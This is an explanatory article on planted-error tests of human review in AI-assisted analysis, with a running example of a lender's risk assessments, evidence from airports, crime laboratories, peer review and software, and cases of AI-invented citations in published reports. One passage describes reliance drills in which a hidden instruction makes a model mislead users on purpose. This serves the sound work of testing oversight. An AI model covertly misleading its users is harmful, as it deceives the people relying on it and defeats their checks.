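# Planted-error tests of human review in AI-assisted analysis

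## What does a planted-error test of an analytic workflow measure?

A planted-error test measures how many mistakes an organisation catches in its own analysis before anyone acts on them. Testers put known errors into ordinary work, record the point at which somebody catches each one, and count those that nobody catches. The method predates its use with AI, and airports, laboratories, journals and software teams all have versions of it. It now also applies to organisations where an AI model extracts data, runs analyses or drafts assessments, and people (and increasingly other AI systems) check its work for mistakes.

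A planted-error test measures the review process as a whole, not the AI model's accuracy. Its result is a poor basis for judging one employee.

### An example workflow

Suppose a lender wants to know how risky its corporate borrowers are. An AI model extracts figures such as revenue and debt from company reports and drafts a risk assessment. A program runs a check, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. An analyst reviews the draft, a second reader reviews the analyst's version, and the lender releases the assessment to its credit committee. This sequence, from source material to a finding that someone acts on, is an *analytic workflow*. It has three *review steps*, which are points where a person or a program can stop, correct or pass an output. If the lender gave the second reading to another AI system, that system would be an *AI reviewer*.

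Suppose the model reads a debt of 420 million as 42 million. Nobody intended this, so it is a *natural error*. A *planted error*, also called a "seeded error" in the literature, can look exactly the same, but the *test controller* put it there on purpose. The controller is one of the few people who know which errors belong to the test and who can withdraw them. The controller needs a *reference answer* for every item to tell whether a reviewer caught an error or just made a lucky change. A reference answer is the correct result, established independently of both the model and the reviewers.

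Say the controller plants 40 wrong figures over three months, with this outcome:

| Review step | Planted errors arriving | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Analyst | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Second reader | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Whole workflow | 40 | 30 | 75% |

The *catch rate* is the share of planted errors that a review step, or the whole workflow, identifies. For a single step, the sensible denominator is the number of errors that reach it. The second reader catches five of the 15 errors that reach that step, so the catch rate is a third rather than an eighth, which would be the share of all 40 planted errors. Ten errors pass every step and would have gone to the committee, so the *end-to-end miss rate* is 25%.

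Reviewers can catch an error without replacing it with the right figure. If they enter the correct number for 27 of the 30 caught errors, the *repair rate* is 90%. In the other three cases, the analyst may have replaced one wrong figure with another. The committee would then have received 13 wrong figures, although the end-to-end miss rate counts only 10. Reviewers can also flag or change figures that were correct. If they do this to 6 of 200 correct figures, their *false alarm rate* is 3%. A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer could catch every error by flagging every figure.

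### Accuracy, looking, noticing and repair

A manager who asks whether human review "works" may be asking whether the model's outputs are correct, whether a reviewer looks at them, whether the reviewer notices an error, or whether somebody corrects it before the assessment goes out. An organisation can measure the outputs' accuracy without reviewers by comparing them with reference answers. Computer logs provide some evidence of whether a reviewer looked at the outputs.

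Noticing is harder to define. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening where needed, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They treat monitoring as signal detection, which means picking out evidence of a problem from other information. To succeed, the overseer must have the relevant information, detect it, and interpret it correctly. In the lender's workflow, each condition can fail separately, even when an analyst reviews the draft. An analyst who has only the draft cannot tell that 42 million should be 420 million. An analyst with the company report open can tell, but may skip that line. Another may see both numbers and assume that the company changed its reporting unit.

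A court case shows how much error detection depends on the information available. *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, an opinion piece by Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, describes Arbuckle v Tanner, in which one side filed AI-generated transcripts bearing a real court transcriber's name and signature. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies by comparing the two. They would have been unlikely to find these by reading the filed version more closely.

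Hopkins also gives an example of noticing errors without repairing them. In JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes, an AI-generated draft cited legal authorities that did not exist. The Florida lawyer later told the appeal court that he had spotted them and prepared a clean version without them, but the uncorrected draft still reached the court. If his account is right, a test that measured only detection would have counted this as a success.

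### Why override rates, review times and sign-offs fall short

Most organisations already hold some data on their reviewers. The commonest figure is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that a reviewer changes. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, and assume that the reviewer changes whatever he or she flags. The override rate *r* is then

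r = p·c + (1 − p)·f

The organisation observes *r* and wants to know *c*, but it does not know *p* or *f* either. Quite different situations produce the same number. Suppose the lender sees an override rate of 2%:

- The model may be wrong 2% of the time, with a reviewer who catches every error and never touches a correct figure. Nothing wrong gets out.
- The model may be wrong 20% of the time, with a reviewer who catches one error in ten. Then 18% of all figures go out wrong.
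- The model may never be wrong, and the reviewer spoils one correct figure in fifty.

An override rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the model may have made no errors or the reviewer may not be reading its output. A falling rate can mean that the model has improved or that the reviewers have tired of checking it.

Planting errors removes the ambiguity about what overrides measure. The controller knows that every planted item is wrong, so *p* equals 1 for those items and the formula reduces to r = c. For items that the controller has verified as correct, *p* equals 0 and r = f.

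Time per item has a more limited use. Spending only ten seconds on a forty-page assessment is decent evidence that the reviewer didn't read it, but a ten-minute review doesn't show that they noticed any errors in the analysis, since they may have spent the time checking minor details such as page numbers.

Sign-off records are weaker still, since they document only that somebody approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives two reasons why people may approve something without paying attention to it. One is "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. The other is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, but a reviewer with a long queue of similar drafts is in a comparable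 position. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) adds that an organisation can keep human review in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to scrutinise anything. Both papers argue a position and neither measures how often this happens, so they give good reason to doubt a sign-off but no estimate of reviewers' catch rate.

### A reviewed report with invented sources

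Professional firms and governments have released several AI-assisted documents containing invented material. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in 2026 after GPTZero, an AI-detection startup, found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to the source they named, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. A civil rights group had counted at least six invented sources among the 67 in the policy's bibliography, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. KPMG said it expects "human oversight to validate content", and the South African minister promised consequences for those responsible for "drafting and quality assurance". Neither statement described the checks the document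 had gone through.

Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government is an older case but a better documented one, because two departments released their correspondence under freedom-of-information law. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software the department uses to enforce the obligations of job seekers on income support. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, and the department published it online on 14 August, as the news site Region reported.

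In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that its team had used generative AI for two publishing tasks near the end of the project. The team gave the tools a complete source list and draft citations, and told them to complete the citations in line with a style guide. It also gave them a prepared summary of a court case to shorten. Deloitte said it had trained the whole team in the importance of reviewing outputs against source materials. The output went through a review before use, and "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified".

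The errors that got through were not subtle. Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) lists six footnotes citing a nonexistent book attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, one citing a second nonexistent book attributed to her, and another citing an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that nobody could find. The report also quoted a federal judge, but according to a journalist's enquiry that the department forwarded to Deloitte, the court orders contain neither the quotation nor the two numbered paragraphs it was attributed to.

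Chris Rudge, an outside academic, caught the error after release because he knew the subject. Fortune (2025) reported that when he came across the Crawford title, he knew immediately that something was wrong, since he had never heard of the book and it sounded preposterous.

The client had also looked at the footnotes. On 1 July, three days before delivery, a department official emailed Deloitte a list of twelve "initial formatting issues": nine broken links, including one in footnote 47, and three problems with page numbers. In the released report, footnote 48 cites the invented Crawford book. The email and Deloitte's letters do not establish whether the draft the official checked already cited it, and the official was looking for formatting faults, not false sources. Still, a log of this check would have shown a conscientious person working through the notes link by link. The department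 had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code. In a September 2025 letter, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released in a second set of documents, it complained that Deloitte had never told it that generative AI had caused the citation errors.

Deloitte did not state who carried out its own review, how long it took, or how many errors it corrected. Nobody can compute a catch rate from "some errors, not all" because the number caught and a reliable total are both missing. In a letter of apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". This is consistent with the September letter if somebody reviewed the output but not in the way the firm's procedures require, though it is unclear from the published letters whether that happened.

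Correcting the report took several rounds. On 22 August, the day the first enquiry arrived, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list. Five days later the journalist raised the court quotation, and the case summary in the body of the report also needed correction. Deloitte delivered a revised version on 26 September, after a new review under its Chief Risk Officer, and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that another version replaced it on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", but does not list them.

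The department's own follow-up check shows why a test needs many planted errors. Its staff checked only references, going through all 141 footnotes of the final report and marking each reference "Accurate" or "Review required". Five footnotes make the same mistake, citing an ombudsman's report from 2017 as report number 3. The staff flagged three of them, noting in two places that the correct number is 2, and marked the other two "Accurate". One catch therefore does not mean that reviewers will catch the next error of the same kind. Five cases are far too few for an estimate, and it is unclear how many people did the checking.

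### Two meanings of a "wrong model"

When people call an AI model wrong, they often mean that it produces isolated wrong outputs among correct ones. The invented titles in the Deloitte report were errors of this kind. A reader could have exposed each one by looking up that title alone, and many of the neighbouring references were genuine. The debt of 420 million that became 42 million is another example.

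They may also mean a *systematic model fault*, which makes the model wrong in the same way across many outputs. Suppose the lender's model leaves lease obligations out of debt for every company it reads, so every borrower looks safer than it is. The drafts are consistent with each other and with last quarter's, so an analyst who compares borrowers sees nothing odd. Two hundred assessments with this fault do not give reviewers two hundred independent chances to notice it, because whatever hides it in the first probably hides it in the rest.

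Gaube and colleagues draw a related distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist amends an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people watch the system's behaviour in aggregate and can retrain or redesign it. The lender's analyst and second reader both provide real-time oversight, and quite possibly nobody provides systemic oversight. Testing systemic oversight may take a *reliance drill*, a planned exercise in which the organisation deliberately makes the AI advice worse to see whether its users notice. The lender cannot tell from the 75% catch rate on forty misread figures whether anyone would ever find the missing leases.

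## What have such tests found in airports, laboratories, journals and software?

Tests in older fields have mostly used isolated errors, closer to the lender's misread debt than to its missing leases. Reported catch rates range from under 5% in one set of covert airport tests to 100% in a crime laboratory. Much of that variation comes from how the testers made the errors and what they counted as a catch, so the tests' designs matter as much as their catch rates.

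### Fictitious weapons and real ones at airports

Airport screeners seldom see a real bomb or gun, and people are worse at finding things that rarely turn up. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images during normal work. With cabin baggage, it inserts a pre-recorded image of a weapon at a random position in the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener judges the bag as usual and learns immediately if they caught or missed a planted weapon. The software also logs the result for supervisors.

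This design produces many trials under working conditions without anyone bringing a weapon into the airport. A screener's record becomes a reliable measure only after about 100 planted images, and only if the images are hard enough. Few people who review written assessments will ever see 100 planted errors, which is another reason to measure the review process rather than individual reviewers.

The feedback keeps a false alarm from spreading and gives screeners practice that real threats are too rare to provide. Because screeners see far more weapons than they otherwise would and hear about every miss, their catch rate measures screening only with the system switched on. That is enough for an airport that never switches it off, but an organisation that plants errors for three months and then stops can't assume that its reviewers will stay as alert.

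Screeners can spot some planted weapons because the image looks wrong. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners who rated a representative sample of projected images judged that 24% contained visible artifacts and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or float at 45 degrees in a bag where everything else lies flat. A screener who notices the oddity is credited with a detection without having recognised the weapon. The same could happen in the lender's workflow if the controller typed "42m" into a draft that uses "million" everywhere else.

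Airports can also reuse their planted errors, but lenders can't. One set of requirements specifies a library of at least 1,000 images, made from 250 objects in different orientations, with at least 100 new images a year. An image of a gun can be used with any bag, but a debt of 42 million is an error only if the company owes some other amount. The controller therefore has to make each error for a specific document and establish the right answer each time.

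Threat projection tests only how screeners judge the X-ray image. A covert test also covers what happens next. An undercover tester tries to take a real or dummy weapon through the checkpoint, and even if a screener sees something odd, a colleague still has to search the bag, find the object and stop the passenger. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got prohibited items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, an end-to-end miss rate of 96%. This is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary smuggler would succeed, because the number of attempts was small and the testers' job was to find weak points.

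The lender could imitate either kind of test. It could change a figure on the analyst's screen, much like threat projection, to measure one review step. Or it could insert a doctored company report at the start, much like a covert test, which would also show whether an analyst's doubts reach the credit committee.

### Laboratory samples with known results

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites two precedents for testing the people who review AI agents' work. One is threat projection. The other is *proficiency testing*, in which clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patient samples or face sanctions. In most such tests, the staff know which samples are test samples but not what they contain.

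Organisers of laboratory tests are good at controlling difficulty. *Results of Proficiency Testing for Trichinella in Poland, 2015–2019* describes a test for a parasitic worm that people can catch from infected meat. Each of the 365 to 394 participating laboratories received four samples: one clean, one with a single larva, which is the least the method can detect, and two with three and five larvae. The clean sample reveals false alarms, and the others show whether a laboratory misses only the faintest contamination or obvious cases too. A controller could do much the same with borrowers' debts by leaving some figures correct and changing some by a few per cent and others by a factor of ten.

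Interpretation is harder to test than counting larvae, but clinical genetics laboratories have a workable way to do it. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* describes a programme in which most specimens came from patients with confirmed diagnoses, and several reference laboratories tested each specimen before the organisers sent it out. Participants received a clinical history with each specimen and reported both the abnormal substances they found and the most likely diagnosis, choosing from a fixed list. Their answers show whether a laboratory missed a substance or measured it correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. In an assessment of a borrower, a test can likewise separate errors in the debt figure from errors in the judgement that the debt is manageable. The fixed list makes marking easy, but it also means participants don't have to think of the possibilities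 themselves, as a reviewer of a written assessment must.

Failures can also come from reporting. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* examined 3,807 test challenges at specialised hospitals in northwest Ethiopia between 2020 and 2022. The laboratories failed 32.4% of them. Results reported without an appropriate unit of measurement had about 7.5 times the odds of failure, after adjustment for other factors. A laboratory can measure a sample correctly but report a result that a doctor can't use because the unit is missing or wrong. The lender has a similar problem when a missing column heading leaves it unclear whether figures are in thousands or millions.

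### Blind cases at a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories also take proficiency tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) claimed in a press release that analysts in every American crime laboratory knew when they were taking one. The center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, had begun hiding its tests among real cases in 2015. A 1977 national study gave it some reason to do so, since laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on disguised samples than on declared ones.

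Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how the laboratory creates a planted case. Its Quality Division, which is separate from the sections that do the analysis, invents a suspect, an address and an offence, and obtains a real police case number. Staff then make or buy the evidence, such as a blood sample with a known alcohol concentration, and pack it as the police would. The evidence enters through the police property room. The request for analysis carries the name of a real officer, who has agreed to this and is warned in case an analyst calls with a question. By 2018 the laboratory aimed for planted cases to equal 5% of each section's monthly caseload.

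The laboratory submitted 973 cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018 and finished 901 of them in that time. It rated all 901 satisfactory. Analysts recognised 51 as tests, or 5.7%. The share is 5.9% without the 40 firearms verifications in which the examiners knew they were taking part. Recognition was much more common for seized drugs (31 of 284 cases) than for blood and urine (13 of 381).

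Analysts recognized tests from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so Quality Division staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. One examiner correctly guessed that a case was a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. The laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for each test they identify and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. They have to explain their reasoning, which helps the Quality Division make better test cases. The figures still don't include suspicions that analysts keep to themselves.

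The laboratory mishandled one planted drugs case despite its perfect score. The submission form had a ticked box requesting fingerprint processing as well as drug analysis. A supervisor and then the analyst were supposed to check for the tick, but both missed it. The drug analysis went ahead, which voided the fingerprint request. The laboratory later added a third check. It could find the fault only because the test case had gone through the ordinary paperwork, and a score for identifying the right drug would not have shown it. Similarly, an AI-assisted assessment can have every figure right and still leave one of the client's questions unanswered.

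The controllers made mistakes too. An analyst once reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst was correct, because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. When a reviewer disagrees with the reference answer, the controller should therefore check that answer before marking the reviewer wrong.

Firearms work brings Houston closest to the difficulty of written analysis, because experts may disagree about what the evidence supports. Examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. They can declare a match, exclude one, or call the comparison inconclusive. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 planted cases completed between 2015 and 2021. For the comparisons where the laboratory knew that the true answer was a match or a non-match,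 their counts give these results:

| Examiners' conclusion | Same gun (386 comparisons) | Different guns (143 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 267 (69%) | 37 (26%) |
| Inconclusive | 119 (31%) | 106 (74%) |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

If inconclusive answers don't count as errors, the examiners made none, but they recognised only about a quarter of the non-matches. The laboratory accepts an inconclusive answer if it is technically sound, and it has good reason to. It chose difficult items on purpose, some bullets were damaged, and some guns leave poor marks, so forcing examiners to choose would probably produce wrong matches. But a reviewer who answered "can't tell" to everything would also never be wrong, so the share of such answers has to be reported beside the error rate. Neuman and colleagues report it as 40.3% of 558 comparisons. Excluding the 29 items that were never suitable for comparison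 raises it to 42.5%.

Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory did not consistently record in advance which items it expected to be inconclusive, which makes the dispute harder to settle. They also had to drop 12 comparisons because the invisible ink that identified the bullets had rubbed off or had never been there. In a written assessment, too, the best answer may be inconclusive, such as "the documents do not settle this". If the controller lists the acceptable answers before the test, they don't have to decide afterwards, when the choice determines the score.

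Houston's firearms section also provides some evidence about second readers. The second examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusions, but the laboratory hides them in selected cases. In the period that Hundl and colleagues cover, 8 of 40 such cases led to a consultation because the two examiners reached different conclusions. Among the 51 planted cases, where the second examiner normally saw the first one's work, the records since 2018 show only one disagreement over a comparison. The cases differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the suspicion that a reader who sees a conclusion tends to accept it. In the one disagreement, the second examiner correctly matched two bullets that the first had called inconclusive. After discussing it, they settled on inconclusive, and the section manager agreed because the bullets were stretched and distorted.

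The laboratory has also looked at how difficult its blind cases were after the tests were done. According to CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, researchers measured the quality of 376 fingerprints from 144 of Houston's blind cases to see whether it affected the examiners' conclusions. Organisations that plant errors in text have no comparable measure of difficulty yet, and would have to rely on people to rate how hard each error is to find.

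Materials are often cheap. Houston spent $28,901 on blood-testing supplies in 2018 and nothing on firearms. Labour is a bigger commitment, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme of this size needs at least two full-time staff.

### Manuscripts with inserted flaws

Journal reviewers' work is much closer to that of the lender's analyst. They read an argument without a fixed list of things to look for and comment in their own words. Medical journals have tested them several times with manuscripts that contained deliberate flaws.

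Fiona Godlee and two colleagues ran one of the first large experiments for the BMJ, a general medical journal, and published it in 1998. They put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues published a test at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They sent all 262 of the journal's reviewers a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial, with ten major and thirteen minor errors. About two thirds of those who responded failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

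The BMJ then ran a larger experiment to see whether training helps reviewers (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. Reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a home-study package, and a third received no training. All three groups later reviewed the second and third papers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) gives the average number of major errors found in each paper.

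| Experiment | Flaws counted | Average found |
|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major | about 3.4 (34%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 (29%) |
| Second paper | 9 major | 2.71 (30%) |
| Third paper | 9 major | 3.0 (33%) |

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but the benefit did not last. In the second paper, reviewers found an average of 3.14 major errors after using the home-study package and 2.96 after the workshop, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. In the third paper, about six months later, the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' starting scores. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later found ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions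 to improve the quality of peer review*, another later review, pooled four trials, including the BMJ's, and found no effect on the overall quality of the reviewers' reports, though results varied considerably between trials.

Godlee's team hid the authors' identities from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither had a clear effect on the number of weaknesses the reviewers mentioned.

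These low catch rates probably understate how many flaws the reviewers saw. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers in the BMJ's eight-flaw experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if anyone wanted a fuller list, but nobody asked. The experiment therefore counted her as having missed at least five of the eight. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

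Whether stopping early matters depends on how the review is used. Of the untrained reviewers who read the second BMJ paper, 76% recommended rejection, although the group found only about two of the nine major errors on average. That is a reasonable result for an editor who wants to keep a bad paper out. It would be a bad result for a firm that corrects only the errors a reviewer lists and then releases the document, because about seven major errors would remain. Such a firm could ask reviewers for a complete list, or plant only one error per document so that reviewers have no reason to stop after the third.

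Reviewers also varied a lot in how many errors they found. The standard deviation for the first BMJ paper was 1.9 errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing. It would be about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the other errors. Some reviewers must therefore have been more skilled or thorough than others, so an average from a few people may not hold for the rest of the staff.

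Reviewers also caught some kinds of error more often than others. In all three papers, they found biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other flaw. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it. They were worse at finding errors about the study's context. Reviewers' opinion of the result can also affect what they find. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent reviewers two versions of an invented manuscript that differed in whether the treatment worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although the methods sections were identical. A controller who plants only errors that make borrowers look risky may therefore get an inflated catch rate from a team that hopes to approve loans.

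The BMJ trial is encouraging evidence that free-text comments can be scored reliably, which is a practical concern in testing written analysis. Two researchers, who did not know which group a reviewer belonged to, counted the planted errors that each report mentioned. Their counts agreed very closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two editors who rated the general quality of the same reports agreed less well, at 0.65. People can disagree about how good a review is and still agree on whether it mentions a particular flaw, as long as someone has described the flaw precisely beforehand.

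### Spreadsheets, alone and in groups

Spreadsheets mix text, figures and formulas, much as an AI-assisted analysis does, and a wrong formula often produces a plausible number. In the 1990s, Dennis Galletta and colleagues gave business students a spreadsheet with planted errors. The students found about half of the errors, and did better on paper than on a screen. Unlike an analyst working through a queue of ordinary drafts, they knew they were looking for errors.

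Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, borrowed a method from software teams in which people inspect work line by line, first alone and then together. In his 1999 experiment, students working alone found 63% of the planted errors, while groups of three found 83%.

The gain is worth having, but it is smaller than it would be if inspectors missed errors independently. In that case, three people who each miss 37% of errors would all miss the same error only about 5% of the time (0.37³), so together they would catch about 95%. The groups caught well below that, probably because some errors are hard for everybody, and the second and third inspectors tend to overlook the same ones as the first. Groups can also talk themselves out of a correct finding, as the two firearms examiners in Houston arguably did.

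If the lender tested the analyst and the second reader separately on fresh errors and multiplied their miss rates, the workflow would therefore look safer than it is. Panko's order of work also works well for written analysis. Each person records what they found before the group meets, so there is evidence of anything dropped in the discussion.

### Faults in program code

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed *error seeding* for software in the early 1970s. A team adds known faults to a program, tests it as usual, and uses the share of planted faults found to estimate how many natural faults remain. The estimate is reliable only if both kinds are equally hard to find. That condition is doubtful because a programmer who invents a fault quickly is unlikely to produce one as obscure as a misunderstanding that has been in the design from the start.

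*Mutation testing* uses planted faults for a different purpose, to check a program's tests. Richard Lipton had the idea as a student in 1971, and Richard DeMillo, Lipton and Frederick Sayward set it out in *Hints on Test Data Selection* in 1978. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the existing tests on every copy. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If all the tests pass, the mutant survives, and the tests probably have a gap.

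Suppose the lender has a program that flags any borrower whose debt exceeds four times its earnings. A mutant might also flag borrowers whose debt equals four times earnings. The tests will kill it only if they include a borrower at exactly four times. Knowing which mutant survived is more useful than a percentage alone because it shows which test is missing.

Planted errors can also test the automated step in the lender's workflow. The check that assets equal liabilities plus equity will catch many misread totals. It will not catch an AI model moving 50 million from bank loans to unpaid supplier bills, because both are liabilities and the total stays the same. One planted error of this type is enough to show that the check misses such errors, since a fixed rule gives the same result every time. People are less consistent, so testing a human step takes many trials.

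Small mechanical changes to a program, which produce versions called mutants, can often substitute for natural faults in testing. René Just and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults in five open-source programs. For 73% of them, a test that exposed the real fault also exposed at least one mutant made by common types of change. A team that relied only on those mutants could have overlooked the other 27%. An organisation that plants errors in text has the same problem if it changes only digits and dates and leaves the reasoning intact.

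Some mutants survive because the change doesn't affect what the program does. No test can detect these, so programmers have to identify them and leave them out of the count. Changes that make no difference are far more common in written analysis. If the controller changes "the company's debt is high" to "the company's debt is considerable", a reviewer who leaves it alone hasn't missed an error. Changing "high" to "manageable" may be an error or a defensible opinion, depending on the company and the reader. Before using such a change, the controller could show both versions, unlabelled, to two specialists outside the test, and discard the change if they can't agree which version the evidence supports.

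## Which errors should be planted, and how are they made?

If the lender plants only misread figures, it won't learn how well its reviewers catch invented sources or missing evidence. Most of the errors an AI model can make in an assessment like the lender's fall into six types.

| Type of error | Example in the lender's workflow | Check that could expose it | Evidence the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
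| Wrong value or unit | A debt of 420 million becomes 42 million | Compare the figure with its source | The company report, open at the right page |
| Fabricated source | The draft cites a market study that does not exist | Look up the title and publisher | A catalogue, database or publisher's website |
| Real source that does not support the claim | The draft cites a genuine survey for "demand is growing", but the survey found a decline | Read the cited passage | The full text of the survey |
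| Omitted contrary evidence | The draft leaves out the auditor's doubt that the company can stay in business | Read the documents first and list what the draft should mention | All the documents, including those the draft does not cite |
| Invalid inference or code | The model's code divides a full year's debt payments by six months' earnings | Rerun the calculation and question each step | The code, the input data and the definitions |
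| Overstated confidence | The company "expects to refinance, subject to market conditions", and the draft states that it will | Compare the strength of the wording with the source | The original wording, and a specialist's view of what it justifies |

Omissions are the hardest of these to test, because nothing in the draft points to them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. In one paper, he had removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure and exclusion. A careful reader might ask about unreported measures, but only after noticing that an expected statement is missing. The lender could make such gaps easier to see by listing the points every assessment must cover.

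Catching a false claim about a source can depend on opening the source. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, an AI reviewer that had to download and read the cited work caught 47% of the false claims about sources. The other systems caught at most 27%, including one that had access to the same papers but never fetched any. The advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models knew that literature well enough to catch many false claims from memory. Chris Rudge similarly recognised Deloitte's invented book from what he already knew. The controller should therefore note, for each planted error, whether a reviewer could find it from general knowledge or only by opening the source.

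One mistake often causes another later on. If the model misreads the debt, it will also get the ratio of debt to earnings wrong. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Why Stop at One Error?*, 2025) built a collection of faulty data-analysis programs and recorded both the line that contains each mistake and the line where the program stops because of it. The two lines differ in 356 of the 741 programs with a single error. The lender's controller can likewise classify an error by its cause, and decide beforehand whether questioning the ratio but not the debt counts as catching the error.

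### Four ways to make an error

**Editing an output by hand** offers the most control, because the controller chooses the exact mistake and leaves the rest of the draft as the model wrote it. But a local edit can be easier to find than the natural error it imitates. Suppose a borrower has debt of 420 million and earnings of 70 million. A model that misreads the debt as 42 million will report debt of 0.6 times earnings and probably call the company low-risk. If a controller changes only the debt figure, the correct ratio of 6 and the commentary about high debt remain, so an analyst can find the mistake without opening the company report.

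The controller can avoid this by changing the figure just after the model extracts it, then letting the model write the rest. The error then spreads through the draft as a natural one would. The model may also reword passages unrelated to debt, so somebody has to compare the new draft with the original before using it.

**Instructing a model to err** is faster. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model typically answers correctly when asked which heart condition goes with a particular heart sound. When a hidden instruction tells it to mislead the user, it names a different condition and gives a plausible explanation. The model chooses the mistake, so the controller doesn't know how hard the mistake will be to find until somebody examines it. The hidden instruction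 also asks for "a very short explanation", which could alert reviewers who are used to longer ones.

Narrower instructions give the controller more influence over the error. Zubeldia's team described the kind of error they wanted to a model and asked for a single edit. A program then rejected the edit unless the original passage occurred exactly once, the text had changed, the citations were intact and the document still compiled. These checks prevent clumsy edits, but they can't establish that the new text is wrong in a way that matters.

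Controllers who use this method should expect to discard some errors. *FormalRx* (2026), which covers translating mathematics into a form that computers can check, used a model to make about 70,000 faulty translations from correct ones. About 56,000 compiled, and 52,521 of those also passed a second model's check for the intended kind of error. About a quarter of the faulty translations were unusable, and human checkers might have rejected more.

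A model may also leave traces of its own style in the text it alters. *HalluPeer* (2026), a collection of journal-style reviews with planted false statements, includes a test for this. The researchers trained error detectors on statements planted by one model, then tried them on statements planted by two others. The detectors' scores barely changed, which suggests they weren't relying on the first model's style, although all three models could share some stylistic traits. A lender could run a simpler check by giving altered and unaltered passages, without any sources, to a colleague who knows nothing about the borrowers. If the colleague can reliably tell them apart, something other than the facts is revealing the errors.

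**Using a weaker model** produces mistakes that nobody designed. Yang and colleagues used both this method and the previous one. They had GPT-4o insert faults into working code, and they collected faults from programs written by the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They kept only faults that stopped the program, because these are easy to verify. But this excludes the code errors that should worry the lender most, those that let the program finish and return a plausible but wrong number.

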